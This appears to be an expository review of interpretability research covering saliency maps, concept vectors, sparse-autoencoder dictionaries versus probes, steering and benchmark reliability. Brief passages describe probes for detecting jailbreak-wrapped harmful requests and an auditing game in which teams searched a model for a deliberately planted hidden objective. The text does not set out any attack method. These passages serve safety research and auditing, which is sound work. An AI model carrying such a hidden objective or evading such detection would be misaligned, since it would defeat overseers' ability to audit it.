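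A user who looks at those pictures can at least see the background. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks on X-rays of hands or knees, or on photographs of dogs, and added a misleading cue to the training images of one class. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding the cue to other images changed the prediction to that class more than 85 per cent of the time.

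A user who suspects the tag can take an image that contains it and check whether the map marks it. This worked for the tag and the stripes but less well for the blur. A user who suspects nothing may look only at images without the tag, so the map can't mark it. On such images, the explanations did not reliably distinguish the faulty networks from normal ones. Saliency maps could also wrongly suggest that a normal network relied on the cue. With TCAV, the user must also think of the tag before collecting pictures of it.

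Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge whether dog classifiers were ready for use. Only some participants were told which cues might be present. They saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, a ranking of the training images that most influenced a prediction, or no explanation. None of the explanations helped participants who hadn't been told about the cues. Among those who had, only TCAV helped, and only for visible cues. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, and proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation detect unknown cues.

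### Dictionary features against ordinary probes

Training a dictionary produces features without anyone having to specify them first, so dictionaries might help find unknown cues. But most benchmarks test them on known concepts, because those have right answers to compare with.

The usual tool for detecting a known concept is a probe, a classifier like the one used to find a CAV. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on raw activations with probes trained on dictionary features. They thought the dictionary might help most when labelled examples are few or unreliable, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features is less likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

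They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They recorded Gemma-2-9B's activations on the last token of each text. They tried five kinds of probe on the raw activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks. For the dictionary, they used sparse probing, which here meant fitting a logistic regression to 16 or 128 features.

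With so many probes, one of them will do well on the test data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore chose a probe for each dataset using separate validation data, and only then measured its test score. They did this with and without dictionary probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, they chose a dictionary probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score was slightly lower than without that option. Adding dictionary probes also didn't raise the average score when training examples were scarce or one class was much more common than the other. When the training data contained wrong labels, the validation data were unreliable too, so they compared one dictionary probe directly with logistic regression and found that it did no better.

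Ordinary logistic regression also did better when the test texts differed from the training texts. In one dataset, the task was to identify texts containing the phrase "living room". A single feature did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. The feature did not activate on the French phrase.

An earlier study by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for dictionary probes in detecting text related to the misuse of biology. Those probes used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did this too, the share of datasets on which dictionary probes won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. But the ordinary probes were still using only the last token. The researchers gave them access to the whole text as well, with the score

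Σₜ wₜ (xₜ · v), where the weights wₜ are the softmax of xₜ · q

Here xₜ is the activation vector of token t. Training fits both v, the direction to look for, and q, which determines how much each token counts. The softmax turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. The dictionary's share of wins fell to 8.7 per cent against this baseline. More than half of its apparent advantage had come from using more of the text.

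### Why Google DeepMind changed its plans

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published similar results on a task with obvious practical value, detecting whether a user's request to a chatbot was harmful. Some of the harmful requests came with a jailbreak, a piece of text meant to trick the model into complying. The team trained probes on requests with certain jailbreaks and tested them on other datasets with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The data also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a harmful sentence.

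An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. The best single dictionary feature did worse. Probes using at least five features came close to the linear probe, but most still did worse on the new jailbreaks. The team had expected a few meaningful features to transfer to new situations better than a probe free to use every dimension. Training the dictionaries further on chatbot conversations helped, but the linear probe still did better.

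Smith and colleagues say this result alone would not have changed their plans, but it came alongside other disappointing results, including those on steering and on removing knowledge from models, and known problems such as absorption and low sensitivity. They reasoned that if dictionaries were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat simple methods. They decided to give SAE research a lower priority, at least for a while, and to explore other topics, including model diffing, which compares the insides of two versions of a model, and models deliberately trained to deceive. They still considered dictionaries useful for investigating unexplained behaviour and did not abandon them. They recommended that other researchers spend less effort on improving reconstruction at a given sparsity and more on understanding why dictionaries fail on practical tasks.

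Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment was a poor test of dictionaries because even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that generalize much better than ordinary ones. Neel Nanda, who led the team, reasonably answers that the dictionary probes did worse than the linear probe. If the dictionary had a good feature for harmful intent, that feature should have come close to the linear probe. Either the dictionary missed the concept, or the network doesn't represent harmful intent as a single concept and the linear probe combined many other concepts. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and only the first would be a fault of the dictionary.

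### Steering a model or simply asking it

An alternative to steering with a dictionary is prompting, which is even simpler than using a linear probe. A user who wants a chatbot to mention baseball can ask it to. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting, dictionaries and other methods on 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from published descriptions of dictionary features, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to represent it.

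For steering, each method had to bring the concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 on how well they included the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and read as fluent text (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

which is 0 if any of the ratings is 0. Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method could detect the concept in a text, measured by AUC. The table shows averages over both models and both layers.

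| Method | Detection | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model's weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Dictionary feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

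Prompting was far better at steering than any dictionary feature. Among methods that add a direction to the activations, the difference between average activations also beat the dictionary, and it needs only 144 labelled examples. The linear probe was excellent at detection but poor at steering, a mismatch that also affects concept vectors.

The detection results reflect the descriptions as much as the dictionaries. When Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and used labelled examples to choose a feature, its AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. The dictionary therefore often had a feature that could detect the concept, but the published description belonged to a different one. They acknowledge that the descriptions favour single words over abstract ideas and partly explain the poor scores. The test was also rather easy, since counting words did about as well as the better-chosen feature. A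 language model wrote the positive examples, and word counts can exploit patterns in its writing. But choosing features from labelled examples did not improve steering, so the descriptions can't explain the whole gap there.

### A reply with better-chosen features

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied in May 2026 that AxBench had underestimated dictionaries. They replaced the descriptions written by language models with tags that people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Their method has these steps:

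1. Collect posts and their tags from one of 11 forums, such as cooking, law or sports.
2. For every post, compute the share of tokens on which each dictionary feature is active.
3. Predict that a post has a certain tag if this share exceeds a threshold, and score the predictions with a version of the F1 score that doesn't depend on how common the tag is.
4. Discard tags with fewer than 50 posts, and discard features with an output score (the measure by Arad and colleagues of how far a feature promotes its own tokens) below 0.001.
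5. Keep the 50 best matches between a feature and a tag.

They then steered Gemma-2-9B by holding each feature at a fixed strength. They tested 20 instructions per feature and used cross-validation to choose the strength on different answers from the ones they scored. They present choosing a separate strength for each feature as an improvement, but Wu and colleagues also describe choosing one for each concept.

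Steering scores in several forums were close to the LoRA score from AxBench and well above the dictionary scores there. In one successful case, the experimenters strengthened a feature for alcohol, and the model explained how to say "good evening" in French, then advised the user to drink responsibly. The answer scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, or 1.5 overall. In a less successful case, they strengthened a feature for China, and the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with an article about Beijing. That answer got full marks for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so it scored 0 overall.

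The comparison with LoRA is uneven because Jørgensen and Hansen did not train LoRA on their own concepts, but used the scores that Wu and colleagues had obtained with other concepts and at other layers. They also kept only the best matches, while AxBench used a sample of the published descriptions. The new concepts were probably easier, because prompting also scored higher on them than in AxBench, and LoRA might have improved in the same way. Prompting, the simplest baseline, still did better than the SAEs, although the paper's full title states that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

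The comparison within the study is more convincing. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 randomly chosen features, using their published descriptions, the scores were about as low as in the original benchmark. The features they had selected scored higher even with their published descriptions, so the gain came partly from selecting better features, not only from giving them better names. They tuned the method on one layer and seven forums, and it also worked on another layer and four more forums. It did not work on Llama-3.1-8B, which they could not steer well with its dictionary features.

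Some dictionary features seem able to steer a model about as well as a modest amount of training, if someone uses labelled data to find them. But the same labelled posts could be used to compute a difference between averages for each tag, and the study didn't test that simpler method. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" to the model and see its value mainly in research, where it can confirm that a feature's label describes its effect.

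### Do more interpretable dictionaries steer better?

Users often take good descriptions as a sign that a dictionary will also be good for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this on 90 SAEs spanning five designs, six levels of sparsity and three language models. They gave each SAE an average auto-interpretability score and an average steering score from AxBench, then compared all 4,005 pairs of SAEs. Kendall's rank coefficient was 0.298, on a scale from −1, if the two scores put every pair in opposite orders, to 1, if they put every pair in the same order. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs.

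The link was strongest for the sparsest dictionaries, with a coefficient of 0.54 when about 50 features were active per token. With 520 or more active, it was slightly negative, but not significantly. AxBench used less sparse dictionaries, which could have put them at a disadvantage, but Jørgensen and Hansen found that sparsity made little difference to steering with the features they selected.

Wang and colleagues next selected features by how much strengthening them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B and roughly doubled it on the other two models. It also beat selection by the output score. The abstract reports a 52.52 per cent improvement over that method, but the three models' average scores were only 13 to 41 per cent higher.

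They also report that the link between interpretability and usefulness disappears after this selection, with a coefficient of −0.07. However, that coefficient relates interpretability to the percentage gain from selection, not to the steering score afterwards. Suppose selection raises one SAE's score from 0.10 to 0.30 and a more interpretable SAE's score from 0.20 to 0.40. The first gains 200 per cent and the second only 100 per cent, but the second still steers better. The result therefore shows only that interpretability doesn't predict an SAE's percentage gain from selection. Since all the scores are averages over a whole SAE, the study also doesn't show whether features with better descriptions steer better than others in the same SAE.

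### Finding something nobody was looking for

Many defenders of dictionaries accept these results but argue that the benchmarks test dictionaries on the wrong task. A linear probe is trained on labelled examples of the concept being tested, so it is close to the ideal tool for detecting that concept, whereas a dictionary is trained without those labels. Someone in the discussion of Google DeepMind's results added that a network may have its own version of a concept such as harmful intent, one that differs slightly from the benchmark's. A feature that captured the network's version would score lower on the benchmark but describe the network more accurately.

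On this view, dictionaries are for finding things that nobody thought to look for. Such a discovery is only valuable if another method confirms it, and a simpler method might also have led to it.

Smith and colleagues found a flaw in their data while preparing their experiment on harmful requests. One of the dictionary features that best separated harmful from harmless requests was a feature for question marks. All the harmful examples were instructions, and only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting questions. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before training any of the probes they reported. The linear probe later outperformed the dictionary, but it was trained on data that the dictionary had helped correct. The team was not sure it would have noticed the problem using linear probes alone.

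Kantamneni and colleagues found errors in CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One dictionary feature seemed to be active on ungrammatical text, but it was also active on many sentences labelled as grammatical. The researchers read those sentences and found that many were ungrammatical. Three language models then judged 1,000 sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with about 25 per cent of the labels. In an earlier check, native speakers had disagreed with 13 per cent.

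A logistic regression found the same kind of labelling errors, so the dictionary wasn't necessary to find them. But on the sentences with apparently wrong labels, the single feature agreed with the corrected labels much more often than the regression did. A likely reason is that the regression was trained on the wrong labels, while the dictionary was trained without any labels. However, language models corrected the labels, and a feature from another language model may share some of their mistakes.

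A third case used a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. A feature that was active mainly on punctuation distinguished the two fairly well, with an AUC of 0.82. Kantamneni and colleagues checked the last token of each text and found that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it too was most active on punctuation. The dictionary still had a practical advantage because its features already had descriptions. It can also show several cues separately, whereas an ordinary probe combines them in one direction.

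All these discoveries were about datasets. Smith and colleagues point out that one could make them with a dictionary for a model other than the one under study, because the problem is in the data. Auditing a model tests more directly what a dictionary can reveal about a network. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic organized an auditing game in which teams searched a language model for a hidden objective that its makers had trained into it. Three of the four teams found it, and dictionary features were among their tools. The organizers could check the answers because the objective was planted, as Adebayo and colleagues could with their planted cues. But Marks later reported that semantic search, which finds texts by meaning, also worked well in the game. He concluded that training data are easier to understand without interpretability tools than he had realized.

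Marks expects only about 35 per cent of interpretability's value to come from revealing unexpected problems. He puts more weight on cases where people know about a problem but lack the data to isolate it. For example, a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies may rely on gender. If every nurse in the training data is a woman and every professor a man, no labelled example shows which cue the classifier should use. Marks and colleagues removed the gender cue by having people read the descriptions of dictionary features and switch off those related to gender. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks finds the experiment less impressive as a result, but he stands by the argument because not every unwanted cue corresponds to a list of words. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases would arise often,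 since anyone willing to do that much interpretability work could collect better data instead.

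## Why were weak methods accepted, and how does the field check itself now?

Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a network and compared its saliency maps before and after. The experiment is easy, yet they published it five years after gradient maps appeared. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) asked why such checks came so late and blamed researchers' habits more than the faults of any one method.

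### A diagnosis from 2020

Critics mainly complain that interpretability papers seldom stated a hypothesis that an experiment could refute. They also blame persuasive pictures, which make viewers feel that they understand a network whether or not the picture is accurate. Researchers measured too little and rarely ran controlled experiments to test whether explanations helped people.

Leavitt and Morcos don't reject intuition, but they show how it fails in high-dimensional spaces. In 10,000 dimensions, points drawn from a bell curve almost always lie between 98 and 102 standard deviations from the centre, so they form a thin shell around an empty middle. One might expect them to cluster near the centre, because most values do in one dimension.

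They then improve a weak hypothesis step by step. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function can't be tested, because nobody can say what would count against it. The prediction that such neurons exist is testable, but finding them proves little, since the network might not depend on them. A better prediction is that ablating them lowers accuracy. The strongest version predicts that ablating neurons selective for curves lowers accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. They also give a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on directions spread over many neurons, and specify which result would favour it.

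Some of the evidence for this example comes from their own experiments, in which they trained networks with a penalty on neurons that respond selectively to particular classes. The networks largely did without such neurons and sometimes performed better. They also cite a case in which researchers removed a well-known "sentiment neuron" from a language model, and the model could still label sentiment almost as well.

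A striking criticism, like a weak method, can spread without enough checking. For example, the claim that many saliency methods gave nearly identical maps in the 2018 randomization tests, even after every weight had been reinitialized, is too harsh. In the corrected results, gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, and even guided backpropagation maps eventually became distorted.

### How long did each method go untested?

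The dates provide a rough check on this diagnosis. The table lists an early follow-up test for each vision method. The gap between each method and its test is an upper limit, because a less well-known test may have come sooner.

| Method | Published | Early follow-up test | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation maximization | 2009 | Borowski and colleagues, 2020 | 11 years |
| Gradient map | 2013 | Ghorbani and colleagues, 2017 | 4 years |
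| Guided backpropagation | 2014 | Kindermans and colleagues, 2017 | 3 years |
| Grad-CAM | 2016 | Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2017 | 1 year |
| Integrated gradients | 2017 | Ghorbani and colleagues, 2017 | under 1 year |
| TCAV | 2017 | Pfau and colleagues, 2021 | 4 years |

The four saliency methods appeared over four years, but follow-up work tested all of them in 2017. The delay seems to have depended less on the method than on when researchers started testing. Researchers didn't lack the technology to test sooner, either. Leavitt and Morcos point out that randomization and a rank correlation were enough to reach most of the 2018 conclusions.

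Persuasive pictures explain only part of the delay in testing these methods. Activation maximization went untested the longest, but for much of that time its pictures were mostly noise, and the polished images of 2017 were tested after only three years. A method that produces numbers can evidently go unexamined for as long as one that produces pictures. TCAV produces a number and came with a significance test, and Leavitt and Morcos even present concept vectors as a response to the difficulty of measuring saliency. A year later, Pfau and colleagues found that the significance test accepted every unrelated pairing of concept and class they tried.

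Making a testable claim didn't ensure a prompt test either. Olah and colleagues claimed in 2017 that optimized images isolate causes, but the experiment that tested this with partly covered photographs came four years later.

User studies had little immediate effect on the use of saliency methods. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found no benefit from Grad-CAM maps in 2017, though their groups were small. Leavitt and Morcos list nine applications to medical images, four of them from 2018 or 2019.

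Most of the testers in the table had not invented the method they tested. Grad-CAM is the exception, since Devi Parikh co-wrote both the paper that introduced it and the user study. Some early criticism came from rivals. Leavitt and Morcos credit the papers that introduced integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with noticing that many saliency studies lacked a baseline for comparison. Rivals have a reason to look for faults, but they may also choose criteria that their own method meets, as integrated gradients met the axioms its inventors proposed.

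### Repairs, and the people who made them

Geirhos and colleagues compare the history to Hegel's thesis, antithesis and synthesis. Someone introduces a method, someone else shows that it fails, and an improved method starts the next round. For saliency maps, they cite guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, then the tests by Adebayo and colleagues and by Nie and colleagues, then repairs such as the one by Gupta and Arora. Leavitt and Morcos add that some repaired methods later proved to have serious limitations too, which they consider normal in science. Because a repair may fix only the fault that a test exposed, passing that test is weak evidence that the repaired method is sound.

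Feature dictionaries have been through part of a similar cycle. Researchers described absorption in 2024, and Matryoshka dictionaries, introduced that December, showed less of it. But Tian and colleagues found that Matryoshka features also become less sensitive to similar text as the dictionary grows.

Some people who introduced explanation methods later helped test other ones. Been Kim is the first author of the TCAV paper and a senior author of both the 2018 randomization study and the criticism of feature visualization by Geirhos and colleagues. Neither of those papers tested TCAV. (Sunnie Kim, who worked with Ramaswamy on concept vectors, is a different person.) Dumitru Erhan, who introduced activation maximization in 2009, helped write two of the main tests of saliency maps, the one that shifted pixel values and the one that removed pixels and retrained the network.

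Chris Olah is the first author of the 2017 article on feature visualization and the last author of the 2023 dictionary paper by Bricken and colleagues. Shan Carter, who worked on *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, is also an author of the 2023 paper. Some methods carried over with them. The 2023 paper's criteria for a good dictionary resemble those in an earlier study of vision units by Cammarata and colleagues, and it borrows a type of plot from that study that weights each example by how active the feature is. Its checks, which included ablation, a network with shuffled weights and blind ratings of random features, were much stricter than those applied to the 2017 pictures.

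Criticism of dictionaries also came sooner, often from people who build them. Neel Nanda published a replication the same month the 2023 paper appeared. He later worked on Google DeepMind's public dictionaries and led the team that lowered the priority of such research. These critics know the technical details, but they aren't neutral, because the criticism affects their own tools and reputations.

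### From pictures to scores

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues wrote that they had searched for a single measure of success and had "yet to find anything satisfactory". They first tried scoring each dictionary by the total information needed to describe it and the activations together, with less being better. But a run with hundreds of features active at a time could score better than a much sparser one, and the scores didn't generally agree with how interpretable the features seemed. They ended up combining reconstruction error with manual inspection, counts of how often features were active, and toy models with known answers.

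Researchers who designed new kinds of SAE mostly compared how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can mislead. A dictionary of unlimited size could give every activation vector its own feature. It would reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active feature at a time, but researchers would learn nothing about the network from it.

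SAEBench therefore uses eight measures. One is the loss recovered, which replaces a layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and measures how well the network still predicts the next token:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

Here H is the normal prediction error, H* is the error when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and H₀ is the error when zeros replace them. If these are 2.5, 3.0 and 12.5, the score is (−9.5)/(−10), or 0.95. The other measures include an auto-interpretability score, sparse probing, a test for absorption, the causal editing test with Paris and Tokyo, and a test of how well biology knowledge can be removed.

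The last two measures ask whether a small group of features contains a whole concept and little else:

- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on data in which, say, profession and gender always go together. The experimenter ablates the features most associated with gender and measures how much better the classifier then identifies professions.
- Targeted probe perturbation starts with a separate classifier for each profession. The experimenter ablates the features most important for one profession, and the score is high if only that profession's classifier gets worse.

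Karvonen and colleagues applied the benchmark to more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs. Matryoshka dictionaries reconstructed activations slightly worse than some others but did best on five of the eight measures at ordinary levels of sparsity. Larger dictionaries usually had better reconstruction and auto-interpretability scores, but in most designs they were worse at separating concepts. The ranking also depended on the network. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka dictionaries lost their advantage at removing spurious correlations.

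Karvonen and colleagues declined to combine the measures into one score because users need different things and any weighting would be arbitrary. They acknowledged that simpler methods beat SAEs on several tasks, but kept those tasks so that the benchmark would cover diverse criteria. A dictionary can therefore lead the benchmark and still do worse than a simpler method on some tasks.

### An audit of the benchmark

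David Chanin, who had studied absorption and helped build the absorption part of SAEBench, later examined whether SAEBench's scores were reliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used three checks to audit six measures of overall quality, including a newer version of sparse probing.

The first was to score the same dictionary five times with different random seeds. Any variation had to come from the measure itself. For the newer probing test, the standard deviation was 0.2 per cent of the average score. For targeted probe perturbation with 50 ablated features, it was 23 per cent. Chanin estimates that two single scores must differ by about

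2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

before the difference is reliable at the 95 per cent level, where s is the standard deviation over the five runs. For that version of the perturbation test, the threshold is 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094.

He next tested whether better dictionaries got higher scores, using 35 dictionaries he trained on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. He measured quality by how closely the learned directions matched the true ones. For sparse probing, the rank correlation between score and quality ranged from 0.48 to 0.87 on tasks with features that the dictionaries could be expected to learn. For targeted probe perturbation with 10 ablated features, it was −0.03. For spurious correlation removal, it reached 0.65 with 10 ablated features but fell to −0.64 with 500, where better dictionaries tended to score worse. Even with 10, a perfect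 dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

For the third check, Chanin scored dictionaries repeatedly during training. When he ablated 500 features, scores on both tests fell as training went on, as if an untrained dictionary were better than a trained one. He also trained four similar Matryoshka variants three times each. Only 7 of 34 scores differed between the variants by clearly more than chance. On several others, including ordinary sparse probing with one feature, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs.

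Chanin advises against using spurious correlation removal or targeted probe perturbation. This weakens part of the case for Matryoshka dictionaries, which had done best on five measures, including these two. The newer probing test was the most reliable. It uses the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected, while the original used 5, and it chooses each probe's settings by cross-validation. The overall score for causal editing was also fairly steady and distinguished the similar variants to some extent.

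A steady score may still measure the wrong thing. Chanin could not compare auto-interpretability or causal editing with known answers, because both need a real language model or real text. Korznikov and colleagues had found that partly random dictionaries score nearly as well as trained ones on some of the same kinds of test. Reconstruction error, which SAEBench was designed to supplement, distinguished dictionaries more clearly than any other measure.

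Researchers now use scores for some of what they once judged from pictures, especially when comparing dictionary designs. Scores are easier to check, because anyone can repeat a measurement with another seed or apply it to a dictionary of known quality. The audit came about 14 months after the benchmark. But a researcher who runs the benchmark only once may report a winner that scored best by chance.

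### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found activity in the fish's brain that seemed to respond to the photographs. The researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this with the explanations that interpretability methods produce for random networks. It proposes a significance test in which random networks take the place of the fish:

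1. Apply the method to the trained network and record a score, such as the accuracy of a probe.
2. Randomize the network B times, apply the same method to each random network, and record those scores.
3. Count how many random networks score at least as high as the trained one. Call this number r.
4. Compute p = (1 + r) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 it is about 0.01.

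The paper does this for three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. On BERT, probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better than probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did so only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain the information, since even random layers pass on much of what the word vectors contain.

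The last task was predicting the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. This time the random networks kept the trained word vectors, which already explained about 45 per cent of the variance in location. The random layers reduced this to about 38 per cent, whereas the trained layers increased it slightly. By the end of the network, the gap between the trained network and the random ones was large compared with the spread among the random ones. The test can therefore confirm a real effect, though a smaller one than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

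The paper describes such tests as computationally feasible because many methods need no retraining. They are less feasible for SAEs, since each random network needs a new dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2, so the tests are practical for small models, but training a hundred dictionaries for a large model would take far more compute.

Better statistics can't solve every problem, and the paper separates four kinds of failure:

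- **Estimation error.** The result changes with the seed, the sample or the settings, or the researcher ran many tests without correcting for them. TCAV scores that vary from run to run are an example.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. A search for single directions would fail this way if the network stored a concept in some other form.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as when one dictionary lists colours and shapes and another lists their combinations.
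- **Mismatch between measurement and claim.** A probe can read a concept from the activations, and the researcher reports that the network uses it.

The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest problem, because more data of the same kind won't resolve it. In its example, two units A and B both copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher switches off B, the output still equals X, so A alone seems to explain the network. If the researcher switches off A instead, B alone seems to explain it. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple. But if the researcher forces A to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1, which B alone can't explain. Forcing B to 1 while X is 0 rules out A alone in the same way, so only an explanation with both units remains.

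In a real network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidate explanations. The paper therefore recommends reporting all those that still fit instead of picking one. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses. That exemption is reasonable, but it also lets researchers avoid the stricter standard by calling a study exploratory while drawing stronger conclusions than exploratory work supports.

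### Proposals for common standards

Several papers in 2026 proposed rules for the whole field. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, build on Leavitt and Morcos and ask for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They want interpretability to reveal faults that ordinary tests of a model's answers miss, which it can do only if a feature means the same thing on new inputs. They cite a case in which researchers used chat-formatted conversations to find a feature for refusing requests, but the feature failed to carry over to ordinary web text in the same model.

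*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) proposes more specific rules and asks NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, the main machine-learning conferences, to add them to their submission checklists. Each abstract would have to state whether the paper claims a cause or only an association. A paper that claims a cause would have to name the method that supports the claim and list its assumptions in a numbered section. For each main assumption, the paper would need a test, an analysis of what happens if the assumption is wrong, or a description of evidence that would count against it. It would also have to discuss how its conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

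A checklist can't settle disputes that arise after publication. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods made them hard to compare. Lan and colleagues also warn that a completed checklist can give a false sense of rigour. They propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticism at any time, and useful practices can gradually become guidelines. One of their examples for dictionaries is to check a feature's recall and whether absorption explains any gaps.

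In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) focus on what each kind of evidence supports. They first ask how far a result depends on how it was measured, citing saliency maps and feature visualizations as warnings. They then distinguish information that is present from information the network uses, and showing that a part affects behaviour from showing what specific job it does. For example, when researchers temporarily silenced a brain region in zebra finches, the birds' song was disrupted at once. After permanent damage to the same region, the song recovered. The immediate effect came partly from disturbance to other regions, so it didn't reveal what the silenced region normally does.

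The proposals are not all independent. Fazl Barez is an author of both the paper by Lee and colleagues and the one by Lan and colleagues. He is also an author of *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the November 2026 survey that cites Lee's paper as evidence of a call for higher standards.

So far, adoption depends mostly on individual researchers. In June 2026, Lan and colleagues wrote that the field had no widely accepted and consistently enforced approach, and the November survey still described the field's standards as evolving. But some studies already follow parts of the advice. The October 2026 study of feature names, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, published its plan before the first run with controls, and Yang and colleagues decided in advance how many wins would count as success.

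*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small language models, also set numerical thresholds before its analysis. It set none for feature visualizations, which it considered impossible to falsify. It credits the thresholds with three of its most useful results, since a claim that missed one had clearly failed and could not be quietly weakened. One of those results was that attribution patching, a shortcut for estimating the effects of interventions, gave estimates that were negatively correlated with the directly measured effects near the end of training.
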